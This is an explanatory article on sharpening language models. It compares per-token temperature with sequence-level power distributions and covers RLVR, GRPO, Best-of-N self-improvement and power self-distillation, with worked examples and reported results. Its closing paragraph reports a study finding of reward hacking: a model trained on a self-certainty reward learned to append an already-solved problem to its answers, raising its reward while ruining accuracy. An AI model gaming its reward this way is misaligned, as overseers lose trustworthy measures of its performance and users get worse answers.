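# Token-level temperature and sequence-level power distributions in language model sharpening

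## What does it mean to sharpen a language model?

Sharpening a language model means moving probability toward the outputs that are already more likely under the model. This can be done without training, by changing the rule that picks words from the model's predictions, or by training the model until its predictions are more concentrated. The subject drew wide interest in 2025, when several groups of researchers proposed that reinforcement learning, the usual way to make language models better at mathematics and programming, mostly just sharpens them. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the sharpening applies to each word in turn or to the answer as a whole.

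### Tokens, sequences and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far (the prefix), the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

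The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the next-token probabilities along the way:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose every token is a word and a model always stops after three words. It gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, "dog" 0.3 after "The", and "barked" 0.5 after "The dog". "The dog barked" then has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09.

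Real answers are much longer, and the product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, averages 600 tokens per answer on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even if each of those tokens had probability 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. For the dog example, the sum is −0.511 − 1.204 − 0.693 = −2.408. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

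### Temperature and greedy decoding

Ordinary sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Over many runs, "barked" follows "The dog" about half the time, and the full sentence "The dog barked" appears in about 9% of runs, which matches its probability under the chain rule.

Temperature, written τ, changes the odds of each draw. The program raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum of the results, so that they add up to 1 again. With α = 1/τ and Z_t for that sum, the new distribution is

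p(token | prefix)^α / Z_t, where Z_t = sum over all next tokens of p(token | prefix)^α

A temperature below 1 makes α larger than 1 and shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. Suppose that after "The dog" the model assigns probability 0.5 to "barked", 0.3 to "slept" and 0.2 to "sang". At temperature 1/2, the program squares these probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, Z_t = 0.38.

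| Word after "The dog" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/2 | Temperature 1/4 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barked | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.866 | 1 |
| slept | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0 |
| sang | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0 |

The last column shows the limit as the temperature goes to zero, called greedy decoding, where the program takes the most likely token at every step. Lowering the temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are but not their order, and a token with probability zero stays at zero.

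### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, even if that doesn't answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, replied with two sentences giving the president's name and the dates of his two terms.

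Post-training is any later training that changes how the model responds. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, where the model learns from example questions and answers; preference tuning, which moves it toward responses people prefer; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In RLVR, the model writes many answers to problems with known solutions, and a program checks them. In the standard form, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise (Yue, Chen et al., 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). Code counts as correct if it passes its unit tests. Training then raises the probability of whole reasoning traces (all the text the model writes, including the answer) that earned a reward of 1, so nobody has to grade the intermediate steps.

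Most experiments in this field use an RLVR algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in their experiments, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses the group average to estimate the expected reward, whereas an older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of similar size to do this. DeepSeek later trained its best-known reasoning model with GRPO (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

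With a group of four answers, one of them right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can push, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model. If all four answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore reward only what the model already sometimes writes, which is one reason for the suspicion that it merely sharpens.

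### One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the effect of such training with two numbers. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. To estimate it without a lucky or unlucky batch distorting the result, one draws n answers, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes for each problem

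pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random batch of k contains no correct answer.

A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to find out which problems a model can solve at all. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report both measures for Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO, on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% and pass@16 from 30.00% to 40.00%.

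Such figures can mislead for two reasons. First, in mathematics a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts, though checks on code are harder to pass by luck. Second, Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sample at a temperature of 0.6, which corresponds to an α of about 1.67, so the "base model" in their comparisons is already mildly cooled.

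### Two things called sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the most general definition of sharpening, which is any process that tilts a base model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score that the model gives its own output. The score could come from using the model as a judge or from a measure of its confidence. Their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response. They use "sharpening" on its own to mean training a model to favour such responses, and treat sampling methods that favour them as a separate, inference-time version. Other authors use the word for both.

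With log-probability as the score, there are two obvious ways to sharpen. The first is per-token temperature, the operation in the table above, which the program repeats at every step with a fresh Z_t. The second goes by the name of the power distribution. It takes the probability of each complete sequence, raises that to the power α, and normalises once, over all sequences:

p(sequence)^α / sum over all sequences of p(sequence)^α

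In the small example, "The dog barked" has probability 0.09 and "The dog slept" 0.054, a ratio of 1.67. Squaring the two sentence probabilities widens the ratio to 2.78. Sampling each word at temperature 1/2 also gives 2.78, because the two sentences differ only in their last word. The two operations give different results when the sentences differ at an earlier word and the candidate words there lead to different continuations. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature compares next tokens without any information about the answers that follow from them. Karan and Du call the equivalence of the two operations a common misconception, which is easy to form from cases like the dog example.

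The two operations also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that lowering the temperature adds almost no computation to ordinary sampling. The power distribution includes a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute for a real model, so any practical method has to approximate the distribution. At very large α, low-temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding, while sampling from the power distribution returns the single most likely complete sequence, which greedy decoding can miss.

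### Does post-training only sharpen?

Some researchers hold that post-training makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. Their main evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that RLVR-trained models beat their base models at small k but fell behind at large k, by about 9 percentage points at k = 128 for a 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark. Others hold that training changes which answers and which steps the model favours, and so builds reasoning that the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR perfects small steps the model can already do and so lets it complete long chains that it could not complete before. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure and reports gains from RLVR at every k when the reasoning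 as well as the final answer has to be correct. Lambert's view is somewhere between the two. He long described post-training as drawing out the potential of the base model, but now expects that view to hold only for light post-training, as companies spend more computing power on reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the question as unresolved.

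In the loosest sense, to say that tuning only sharpens a language model means that the tuned model writes nothing the base model could not have written. That claim is nearly trivial, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so the base model could write anything. Yue and colleagues note that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random tokens would hit on a correct solution. They therefore base their case on numbers of attempts that are practical for a laboratory, such as 128 or 1,024, so their claim is about how many tries the base model needs.

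The strict sense says that the tuned model is the power distribution of its base, for some α. This makes a prediction that can fail, since raising to a power never changes which of two complete answers is the likelier one. It also has a practical consequence, which Karan and Du drew: if training yields nothing more than a sharper base model, one should be able to write down the sharpened distribution, sample from it, and skip the training. (Weaker versions of the claim lie between these two senses.)

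What a measurement proves can depend on whether sharpening means per-token temperature or the power distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that the most likely next token differed between their base model and its GRPO-trained counterpart at roughly 4% of positions. Per-token temperature never changes which token is most likely, so it cannot explain these differences. The power distribution can change it by favouring a less likely token that leads to a much more likely ending, so the differences are not by themselves evidence against it.

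## Why does cooling each token not give a power of the whole sequence?

Per-token temperature and the power distribution both start from p(sequence)^α, but they divide it by different amounts. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole sequence under per-token temperature is the product of the cooled next-token probabilities:

p(x₁)^α / Z₁ × p(x₂ | x₁)^α / Z₂ × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})^α / Z_T

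A product of powers is the power of the product, so the numerators multiply to p(sequence)^α, and the whole expression becomes

p(sequence)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The power distribution divides the same numerator by one constant, the sum of p(sequence)^α over all sequences. But each Z_t is a sum over the tokens that could follow a particular prefix, so its value depends on that prefix. The two distributions are equal only if the product Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T is the same for every sequence the model can write.

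Both operations gave the ratio 2.78 because "The dog barked" and "The dog slept" share all their prefixes and therefore all three normalisers. The operations would also agree for a model that picked each token independently of the earlier ones. In real text, however, the earlier tokens affect how much choice remains for the next one, from almost none to a great deal.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) made this point in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, two years before Karan and Du. They call per-token temperature "myopic" and regard it as a low-compute approximation to what lowering a language model's temperature should do, which is to favour full texts with a high joint probability.

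### An example with four sequences

Suppose a model writes sequences of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Only the token 1 can follow A, so the sequence A1 has probability 0.4. After B, the tokens 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so B1, B2 and B3 each have probability 0.2. A1 is therefore the most likely sequence, even though B is the more likely first token.

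When α = 2, the squared sequence probabilities are 0.16 for A1 and 0.04 for each of the others. The power distribution divides them all by their sum, 0.28. Cooling instead normalises at each step. The normaliser at the first step is Z₁ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. At the second step, the normaliser depends on the first token. It is Z₂ = 1 after A, which has only one continuation, and Z₂ = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after B, which has three equally likely ones.

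| Sequence | Base probability | Squared | Z₁ × Z₂ | Cooled, α = 2 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.520 | 0.308 | 0.571 |
| B1, B2, B3 (each) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.173 | 0.231 | 0.143 |

Sequences sampled from the power distribution start with A 57.1% of the time. Sequences sampled by cooling each token start with A only 30.8% of the time, less often than the original model's 40%.

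The difference comes from the second step, dividing by Z_t. At α = 2, Z_t is the probability that two independent draws of the next token agree, so it equals 1 when the model is certain and shrinks as the model becomes less certain. Dividing by a small Z_t makes the result larger, so cooling compensates for the probability that a sequence loses at an uncertain step, whereas the power distribution does not. For example, if three tokens each have probability 1/3, cooling leaves them at 1/3 at any temperature above zero. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the 1/3, so this step multiplies the weight of each of the three sequences by 1/9.

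When texts differ in length, the power distribution can also shift weight toward shorter ones even where ties leave cooling with no effect. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) normalises short and long texts together by filling every position after the end marker with a dummy token of probability 1. In its toy model, each of two steps offers an ordinary token or the end marker, with probability 1/2 each. A text can end at once (probability 1/2), end after one ordinary token (1/4), or run to two ordinary tokens (1/4). The power distribution at α = 2 changes these probabilities to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Cooling leaves them unchanged because the two options at each step are equally likely.

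### A sum of powers or a power of a sum

A program that writes text from left to right needs next-token probabilities, so it helps to compare the two methods at a single step. Under any distribution over sequences, the chance of a next token is the total probability of all the complete sequences that begin with the prefix and that token, divided by the total for the prefix. Karan and Du apply this rule to both methods. Leaving out the normalisers, the weights are

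- power distribution: sum over continuations of p(prefix, token, continuation)^α
- per-token temperature: (sum over continuations of p(prefix, token, continuation))^α

To weight a candidate next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and then adds the results. Cooling adds the probabilities first, which gives the ordinary next-token probability (times a constant for the prefix), and then raises the total to the power α. In the example, token A has one continuation, so its weight is 0.4² = 0.16 under both methods. Token B has a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 under the power distribution and (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36 under cooling. For α above 1, the sum of the powers is never larger than the power of the sum, and the two are equal only when a single continuation has all the token's probability.

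Cooling each token can give equally likely answers very different probabilities just because they begin differently, whereas a power of the whole sequence keeps them equally likely. Shih and colleagues describe a model that has to choose an action and replies "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and something irrelevant with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the irrelevant replies rarer, but it also favors "tap" over "close", because two of the good replies start with "tap", giving it a probability of 0.6 against 0.3 for "close". If the irrelevant 10% is a single reply, then at α = 4 cooling gives "close door" a probability of 5.9% and each "tap" reply 47%. The power distribution gives all three good replies 33.2% each and the irrelevant one 0.4%.

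### The continuation factor

The power distribution's next-token weight splits into a part that the model supplies directly and a part that it doesn't. For a token a, the probability of a whole sequence is p(prefix) × p(a | prefix) × p(continuation | prefix, a). Raise this to the power α and add up over continuations. The first term is the same for every candidate token and drops out, which leaves

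weight of a = p(a | prefix)^α × C(a), where C(a) = sum over continuations of p(continuation | prefix, a)^α

Cooling uses only the first part. C(a) is the continuation factor, which some papers call the twist. It equals 1 if only one continuation is possible and gets closer to zero as the probability spreads over more of them. In the example, C(A) = 1 and C(B) = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, so B's cooled weight of 0.36 becomes 0.12. Nothing follows the last token of a text, so every continuation factor there is 1 and cooling is exact.

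The continuation factor also links the two ways of normalising. A prefix's factor is the sum, over possible next tokens, of p(token | prefix)^α × C(token). For the empty prefix, this sum is 0.16 × 1 + 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.28, which is the power distribution's normaliser. Z_t is the same sum with every C set to 1, as it would be if the text always ended after the next token.

Like the power distribution's normaliser, C(a) has far too many terms to compute for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion continuations two tokens long. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) consider a sampler that draws the next token by some convenient rule and weights each draw to correct for the rule's errors. They prove that the weights vary least under exactly one rule, the power distribution's own next-token distribution,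 which includes the continuation factors. A rule that only reshapes the model's next-token probabilities cannot match it in general, so practical samplers have to estimate the continuation factor from samples or correct for its absence in some other way.

Shih and colleagues avoid the sum by training. They fine-tune the model on text, weighting each sequence in proportion to p(sequence)^(α−1), so that the new model approaches the old one's power distribution and can generate text at the ordinary speed. These weights vary enormously over long texts, so Shih and colleagues cap them to keep training stable. For long sequences, they also suggest computing each token's weight from a limited number of tokens ahead. The training target is ordinary cooling if that window covers only the current token, and the power distribution if it covers the rest of the text. On a multiple-choice test of analogies,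 the method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small language model GPT-2 by 10% over per-token temperature. Because this is one task and an old model, the result shows that the difference can matter in practice, but not how much it matters for reasoning.

### The difference as a difference in entropy

Tomihari and Sato express the gap between the two methods in terms of Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution q and an order α other than 1, it is

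H_α(q) = log(sum of q^α) / (1 − α)

If q has N equally likely outcomes, H_α(q) is log N for every α, and if one outcome is certain it is zero. When q is the distribution over continuations after token a, the sum inside the logarithm is the continuation factor, so C(a) = exp((1 − α) × H_α(a)), writing H_α(a) for the entropy of what follows a. Now compare two candidate tokens a and b. Their odds under cooling are (p(a | prefix) / p(b | prefix))^α. Their odds under the power distribution are the same ratio times C(a) / C(b). Dividing one by the other gives Tomihari and Sato's identity:

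power odds / cooled odds = exp((1 − α) × (H_α(a) − H_α(b)))

Since 1 − α is negative, the power distribution gives less weight than cooling does to tokens followed by text that is harder to predict. In the example, the entropies are 0 after A and log 3 after B, so at α = 2 the formula gives exp(−1 × (0 − log 3)) = 3. This matches the odds of A against B, which are 0.16 / 0.12 = 1.333 under the power distribution, three times the 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.444 under cooling.

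Karan and Du earlier described the difference as one between tokens with few but likely futures and tokens with many unlikely ones. This is right for extreme cases but a bit loose, because the number of continuations matters less than how evenly the probability is spread among them. Suppose B's three sequences had probabilities 0.58, 0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0.2 each. B would still have three continuations against A's one, but the continuation factor would be 0.935 instead of 1/3. The two methods would then nearly agree, with B coming first 67.8% of the time under the power distribution and 69.2% under cooling.

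For the extreme cases Karan and Du work out exactly when the methods disagree about which token should be ahead. One token has probability ε and a single possible continuation. Its rival has a higher probability ε′, which it divides equally among N continuations. The power distribution ranks the single-continuation token higher, and cooling ranks it lower, whenever

ε′ / N^(1 − 1/α) < ε < ε′

In the A/B example, the lower bound at α = 2 is 0.6 / √3 = 0.346, which is below A's probability of 0.4. At α = 4, the value used in most of Karan and Du's experiments, the bound falls to 0.263, so A would still come out ahead even if its probability were much lower than 0.4.

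The gap can grow very quickly with the length of the text. If token B led to ten two-way ties in a row, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely continuations. At α = 4, the odds under the two methods would differ by a factor of 1,024³, or about a billion. In real text, both tokens usually have long and uncertain continuations, and only the difference between their entropies matters, so the effect can be much smaller.

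However, cooling is not guaranteed to come close to the power distribution. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove that for any α above 1, there is a model of two-token texts for which the two distributions barely overlap. In their version of the A/B example, B is R times as likely as A and has N continuations instead of three. With R = 10 and N = 10,000, A has a probability of 9.1% under the base model. At α = 2, cooling lowers this to 1%, while the power distribution raises it to 99%. A language model is unlikely to behave like this at most steps.

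### What happens as α grows

A stronger α pulls the two methods further apart. In the original example:

| α | A1, cooled | B1, cooled | A1, power | B1, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.231 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.278 | 0.842 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.321 | 0.988 | 0.004 |
| limit | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |

As α grows, cooling each token approaches greedy decoding, which takes B because 0.6 is more than 0.4 and then picks one of three equally likely continuations. Each gives a sequence half as likely as A1. The power distribution instead tends to A1. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in general, the power distribution concentrates on the most likely sequence. Dividing every term p(sequence)^α by the largest such term gives the most likely sequence a weight of 1. The weight of any less likely sequence is a ratio below 1 raised to the power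 α, which goes to zero as α grows. If several sequences tie for the highest probability, they share the total equally in the limit.

At α = 4, B1 is also ahead of A1 in the cooled column, although the base model gives A1 twice the probability of B1. Cooling can therefore reverse the order of two complete sequences, and in this example it does so once α passes about 2.71. The power distribution keeps the order of the sequences but reverses the order of the first tokens, making A more likely than B once α passes 1.58. When α is between 1 and 1.58, neither method reverses either order, but they already give different probabilities.

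### What "looking ahead" means

The continuation factor depends on later text because it is the sum of the powered probabilities of everything that could follow a token. This sum is large when the following text is predictable, whether or not it is correct. The same holds if A and B are two final answers with one and three ways of writing them out, respectively. Powering can then favour A even when B is more likely overall. Researchers often describe the power distribution as looking ahead. Karan and Du write of an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens", and Zhou and colleagues of "planning ahead". The word "planning" suggests too much, because the power distribution has no goal and carries out no search.

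Karan and Du argue that this should help with reasoning. A few tokens in a solution, which they call pivotal, strongly influence whether it is correct. A bad choice at such a point may be likely on its own but lead only to continuations that are each improbable. They cite earlier research in which sharp turning points of this kind correlated with reasoning failures. Their argument assumes that the model's probability is concentrated on fewer continuations after a good step than after a bad one. If a wrong step leads into a standard routine that the model has memorised, the continuation factor favours the wrong step.

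The power distribution could strongly favor predictable text. Suppose a model gives a bare answer to a question 10% of the time, always in the same words, and writes out a solution the other 90% of the time, in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. At α = 2, the bare answer has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, and all the written-out solutions together have a weight of 0.9² / 1,000 = 0.00081. The power distribution would therefore give the bare answer 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for cooling, whether or not that answer is right. Karan and Du's outputs did not collapse into short answers like this. On MATH500, their approximate sampler's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model.

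## How could a model improve by sharpening its own distribution?

The power distribution only reweights the base model's own probabilities, so it is surprising that sampling from it, or training a model towards it, should give better answers. It is more surprising given the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model that trains only on its own output therefore cannot learn a fact it did not already hold.

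Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that the gain is computational. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Similarly, calculating the probability a language model gives to a finished response takes little computation, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Huang and colleagues call the most likely response hidden knowledge, because the model's probabilities determine it but ordinary sampling may seldom produce it.

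Sharpening helps only if the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best ones for the task. Huang and colleagues call this the sharpening mechanism. It has to be tested empirically, and it fails for some models and tasks.

### What counts as a sharpened model

For a given prompt, let y* be the response with the highest probability under the starting model p. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, whether or not y* is correct. For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the trained model must return the starting model's most likely response at least 60% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

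The most important step is raising the probability of y* above 1/2, because greedy decoding then finds y*. Every prefix of y* also has a probability above 1/2, so each next token of y* is more probable than all the alternatives combined. At 1/2 or below, greedy decoding can fail, as it does for A1 in the earlier example with four sequences. The power distribution at α = 2 raises the probability of A1 above 1/2, so greedy decoding from that distribution returns A1.

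### Two training routes and the role of coverage

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to train such a model. One uses Best-of-N, which draws N complete responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, here the log-probability. Fine-tuning the model on the responses kept for many prompts makes a single draw from the new model resemble the best of N draws from the old one. The other is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both methods do the search during training, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every question.

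Best-of-N can select y* only if at least one of the draws is y*. Ten draws include y* 99.4% of the time if its probability is 0.4, but only 1% of the time if its probability is 0.001, and reaching 95% then takes about 3,000 draws. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient, C, the average of 1/p(y*) over prompts. A few prompts with very low p(y*) can dominate this average. If p(y*) is 0.5 for nine prompts and 0.001 for a tenth, C is about 102.

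In the worst case, any method that can only draw responses and look up their probabilities provably needs a number of draws at least proportional to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for how many different models the training could produce. Fine-tuning on Best-of-N samples needs about C/(δε²) draws, so it is close to the best possible for a fixed δ.

The bound for reinforcement learning also gets worse as the gap in probability between the two most likely responses narrows. Two responses with nearly equal probabilities earn nearly equal rewards, so training has to be very precise to separate them, whereas Best-of-N picks the likelier one however small the difference. But reinforcement learning has the advantage that it can explore. A version with a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses has a bound that does not include C, and for one simple class of models it needs exponentially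 fewer draws than fine-tuning.

These bounds are hard to apply to long answers. If the most likely answers were as improbable as the 600-token answer in the earlier example, C would exceed 10²⁷. Huang and colleagues offer a weaker definition that accepts any response whose log-probability is close enough to the maximum. They also cite studies in which models produced good responses within a practical number of draws, and take these as a sign that C may be small. But those studies concern good answers, and many different texts can end in the same correct number, so a model can be right quite often and still almost never write its single most likely text.

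### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, all with some prior post-training, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and college science. They drew up to 50 responses per question and kept the most likely one. This beat a single ordinary sample for every model on every question set. It did not always beat greedy decoding, but it did so for at least one model on each question set, and each model improved on at least one set.

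Most of the gain came within the first 10 to 20 draws. In some cases accuracy fell as N grew, either because the model was poor at the task or because its most likely responses were short ones that left out the reasoning. GPT-3.5 had the second problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two other self-rewards, log-probability divided by length and agreement with the most common answer, generally gave larger gains than plain log-probability.

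They then fine-tuned two of the models on the most likely of 50 responses. On MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH500 is drawn from, a single sample from the tuned Phi-3.5-Mini was 19.2% more accurate than greedy decoding from the original. The gain was 12.5% on the logic questions and 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run, but they show that training can provide part of the benefit of search.

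### Why the optimum is a power distribution

The reinforcement-learning route has an exact solution. Let q be the trained model's distribution over responses y to a prompt. Training maximises

average under q of log p(y) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log q(y) − log p(y). It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Writing it out and collecting terms gives

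average under q of [(1 + β) log p(y) − β log q(y)]

or, after taking out a factor of −β,

−β × average under q of [log q(y) − (1 + 1/β) log p(y)]

Now set α = 1 + 1/β. Write p_α for the power distribution and S for its normaliser, so that p(y)^α = S × p_α(y). The objective becomes

−β × KL(q ‖ p_α) + β log S

S does not depend on q, so the best choice of q is p_α, which makes the divergence zero. A penalty of β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives Karan and Du's usual α = 4. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to y*.

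In the four-sequence example with β = 1, the objective is −1.27 for the power distribution, −1.33 for the base model and −1.83 for a model that always writes A1. Lowering the token-level temperature with α = 2 gives −1.41, which is worse than the base model because it moves probability away from the most likely sequence.

Huang and colleagues wrote down this optimum, and Tomihari and Sato pointed out that it is the same distribution Karan and Du sample from without training. The result depends on the reward being log p. For any other reward r, such as the reward for correct answers in RLVR, the optimum is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which is generally not a power of p.

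Actual training can also stop far from the optimum that the theorem identifies. Tomihari and Sato trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on its self-reward and tested it on MATH500. At three penalty strengths, ordinary samples from the trained models were right 49.5% to 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% before training. The setting β = 0.33 corresponds to α ≈ 4, though β does not fix α exactly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. At that α, direct sampling from the approximate power distribution reached 71.4%.

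### Power self-distillation

Computing KL(q ‖ p_α) requires samples from q, the model being trained, so the program has to generate new text throughout training. Tomihari and Sato instead minimise KL(p_α ‖ q), which is also zero only when q equals the power distribution p_α but requires samples from p_α. They can draw these samples once and store them, so minimising the divergence amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the stored texts. They call this procedure power self-distillation.

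They took 500 problems from MATH, none of them in MATH500, and produced solutions with Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4. This sampler repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects the change, so it only approximates the power distribution. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions for three passes, without checking whether any were correct. Sampling took more than a day on one GPU, and fine-tuning took less than an hour. The table gives the results on MATH500. "Cooled" means a per-token temperature of 1/4.

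| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 | Accuracy | Mean log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 0.508 | −0.316 |
| Base model, cooled | 0.683 | −0.061 |
| Base model, power-sampled | 0.714 | −0.077 |
| Distilled model, ordinary sampling | 0.643 | −0.089 |
| Distilled model, cooled | 0.722 | −0.043 |

With cooling, the distilled model does about as well as power sampling but needs only ordinary token-by-token generation. Its 0.8-point lead is within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over the base model requires no training. Cooling alone adds 17.5 points, and power sampling adds another 3.1. Without cooling, the distilled model is less accurate than the cooled base model. A perfect copy of the power distribution would have scored 0.714 without cooling, so the fine-tuning only partly reproduced that distribution.

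The cooled samples have a higher self-reward (mean log-probability per token, in the last column) than the power samples, but they are less accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the log-probability of the whole response, without dividing by length. The gap is also only about as large as the variation between runs of the cooled model, and the power samples were ahead on both measures on two harder sets of competition problems. Still, mean log-probability per token is at best a rough guide to which decoding method will get more answers right.

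Distillation helped less with some other models. It raised Phi-3.5-mini-instruct from 44.9% to 47.0% on MATH500, while power sampling raised it to 51.3%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.0% to 63.1% with distillation and to 70.6% with power sampling. Tomihari and Sato don't report how these two starting models score at a lower temperature, so it is unclear how much of either distillation gain a lower temperature alone would have produced. As a control, they also applied power sampling to a network with random weights. Its self-reward rose but its accuracy stayed at zero, as one would expect if sharpening can only bring out what a model has already learned.

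### Training on confidence

Other researchers reward a model for confidence at each token instead of for the probability of its whole response. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, give higher rewards for lower average entropy in the next-token distributions. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform over the vocabulary. Both groups use their score as the reward in GRPO, replacing the check on the answer. Neither score is the log-probability of the response, so the derivation above does not show that the optimum is a power distribution.

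Prabhudesai and colleagues used a confidence reward to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500. A model may gain points just by learning to write its answer where the grading program looks for it, so they also trained the model with a reward for correct formatting alone, and it reached 77.4%. In most of their tests, they trained the model on the test problems without showing it the answers. The exception was GSM8K, where the confidence reward beat the formatting reward for only three of six models. The results are better evidence that a model can adapt to a particular set of problems than that it reasons better in general.

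Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 MATH problems and tested on other problems. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% after training with GRPO using correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO training on mathematics brought no gain. They used greedy decoding for every test, so lowering the original model's temperature could not have produced these improvements.

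A confidence reward is also easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues first computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward but ruined its accuracy. Training was stable when they computed the reward with the current model instead.

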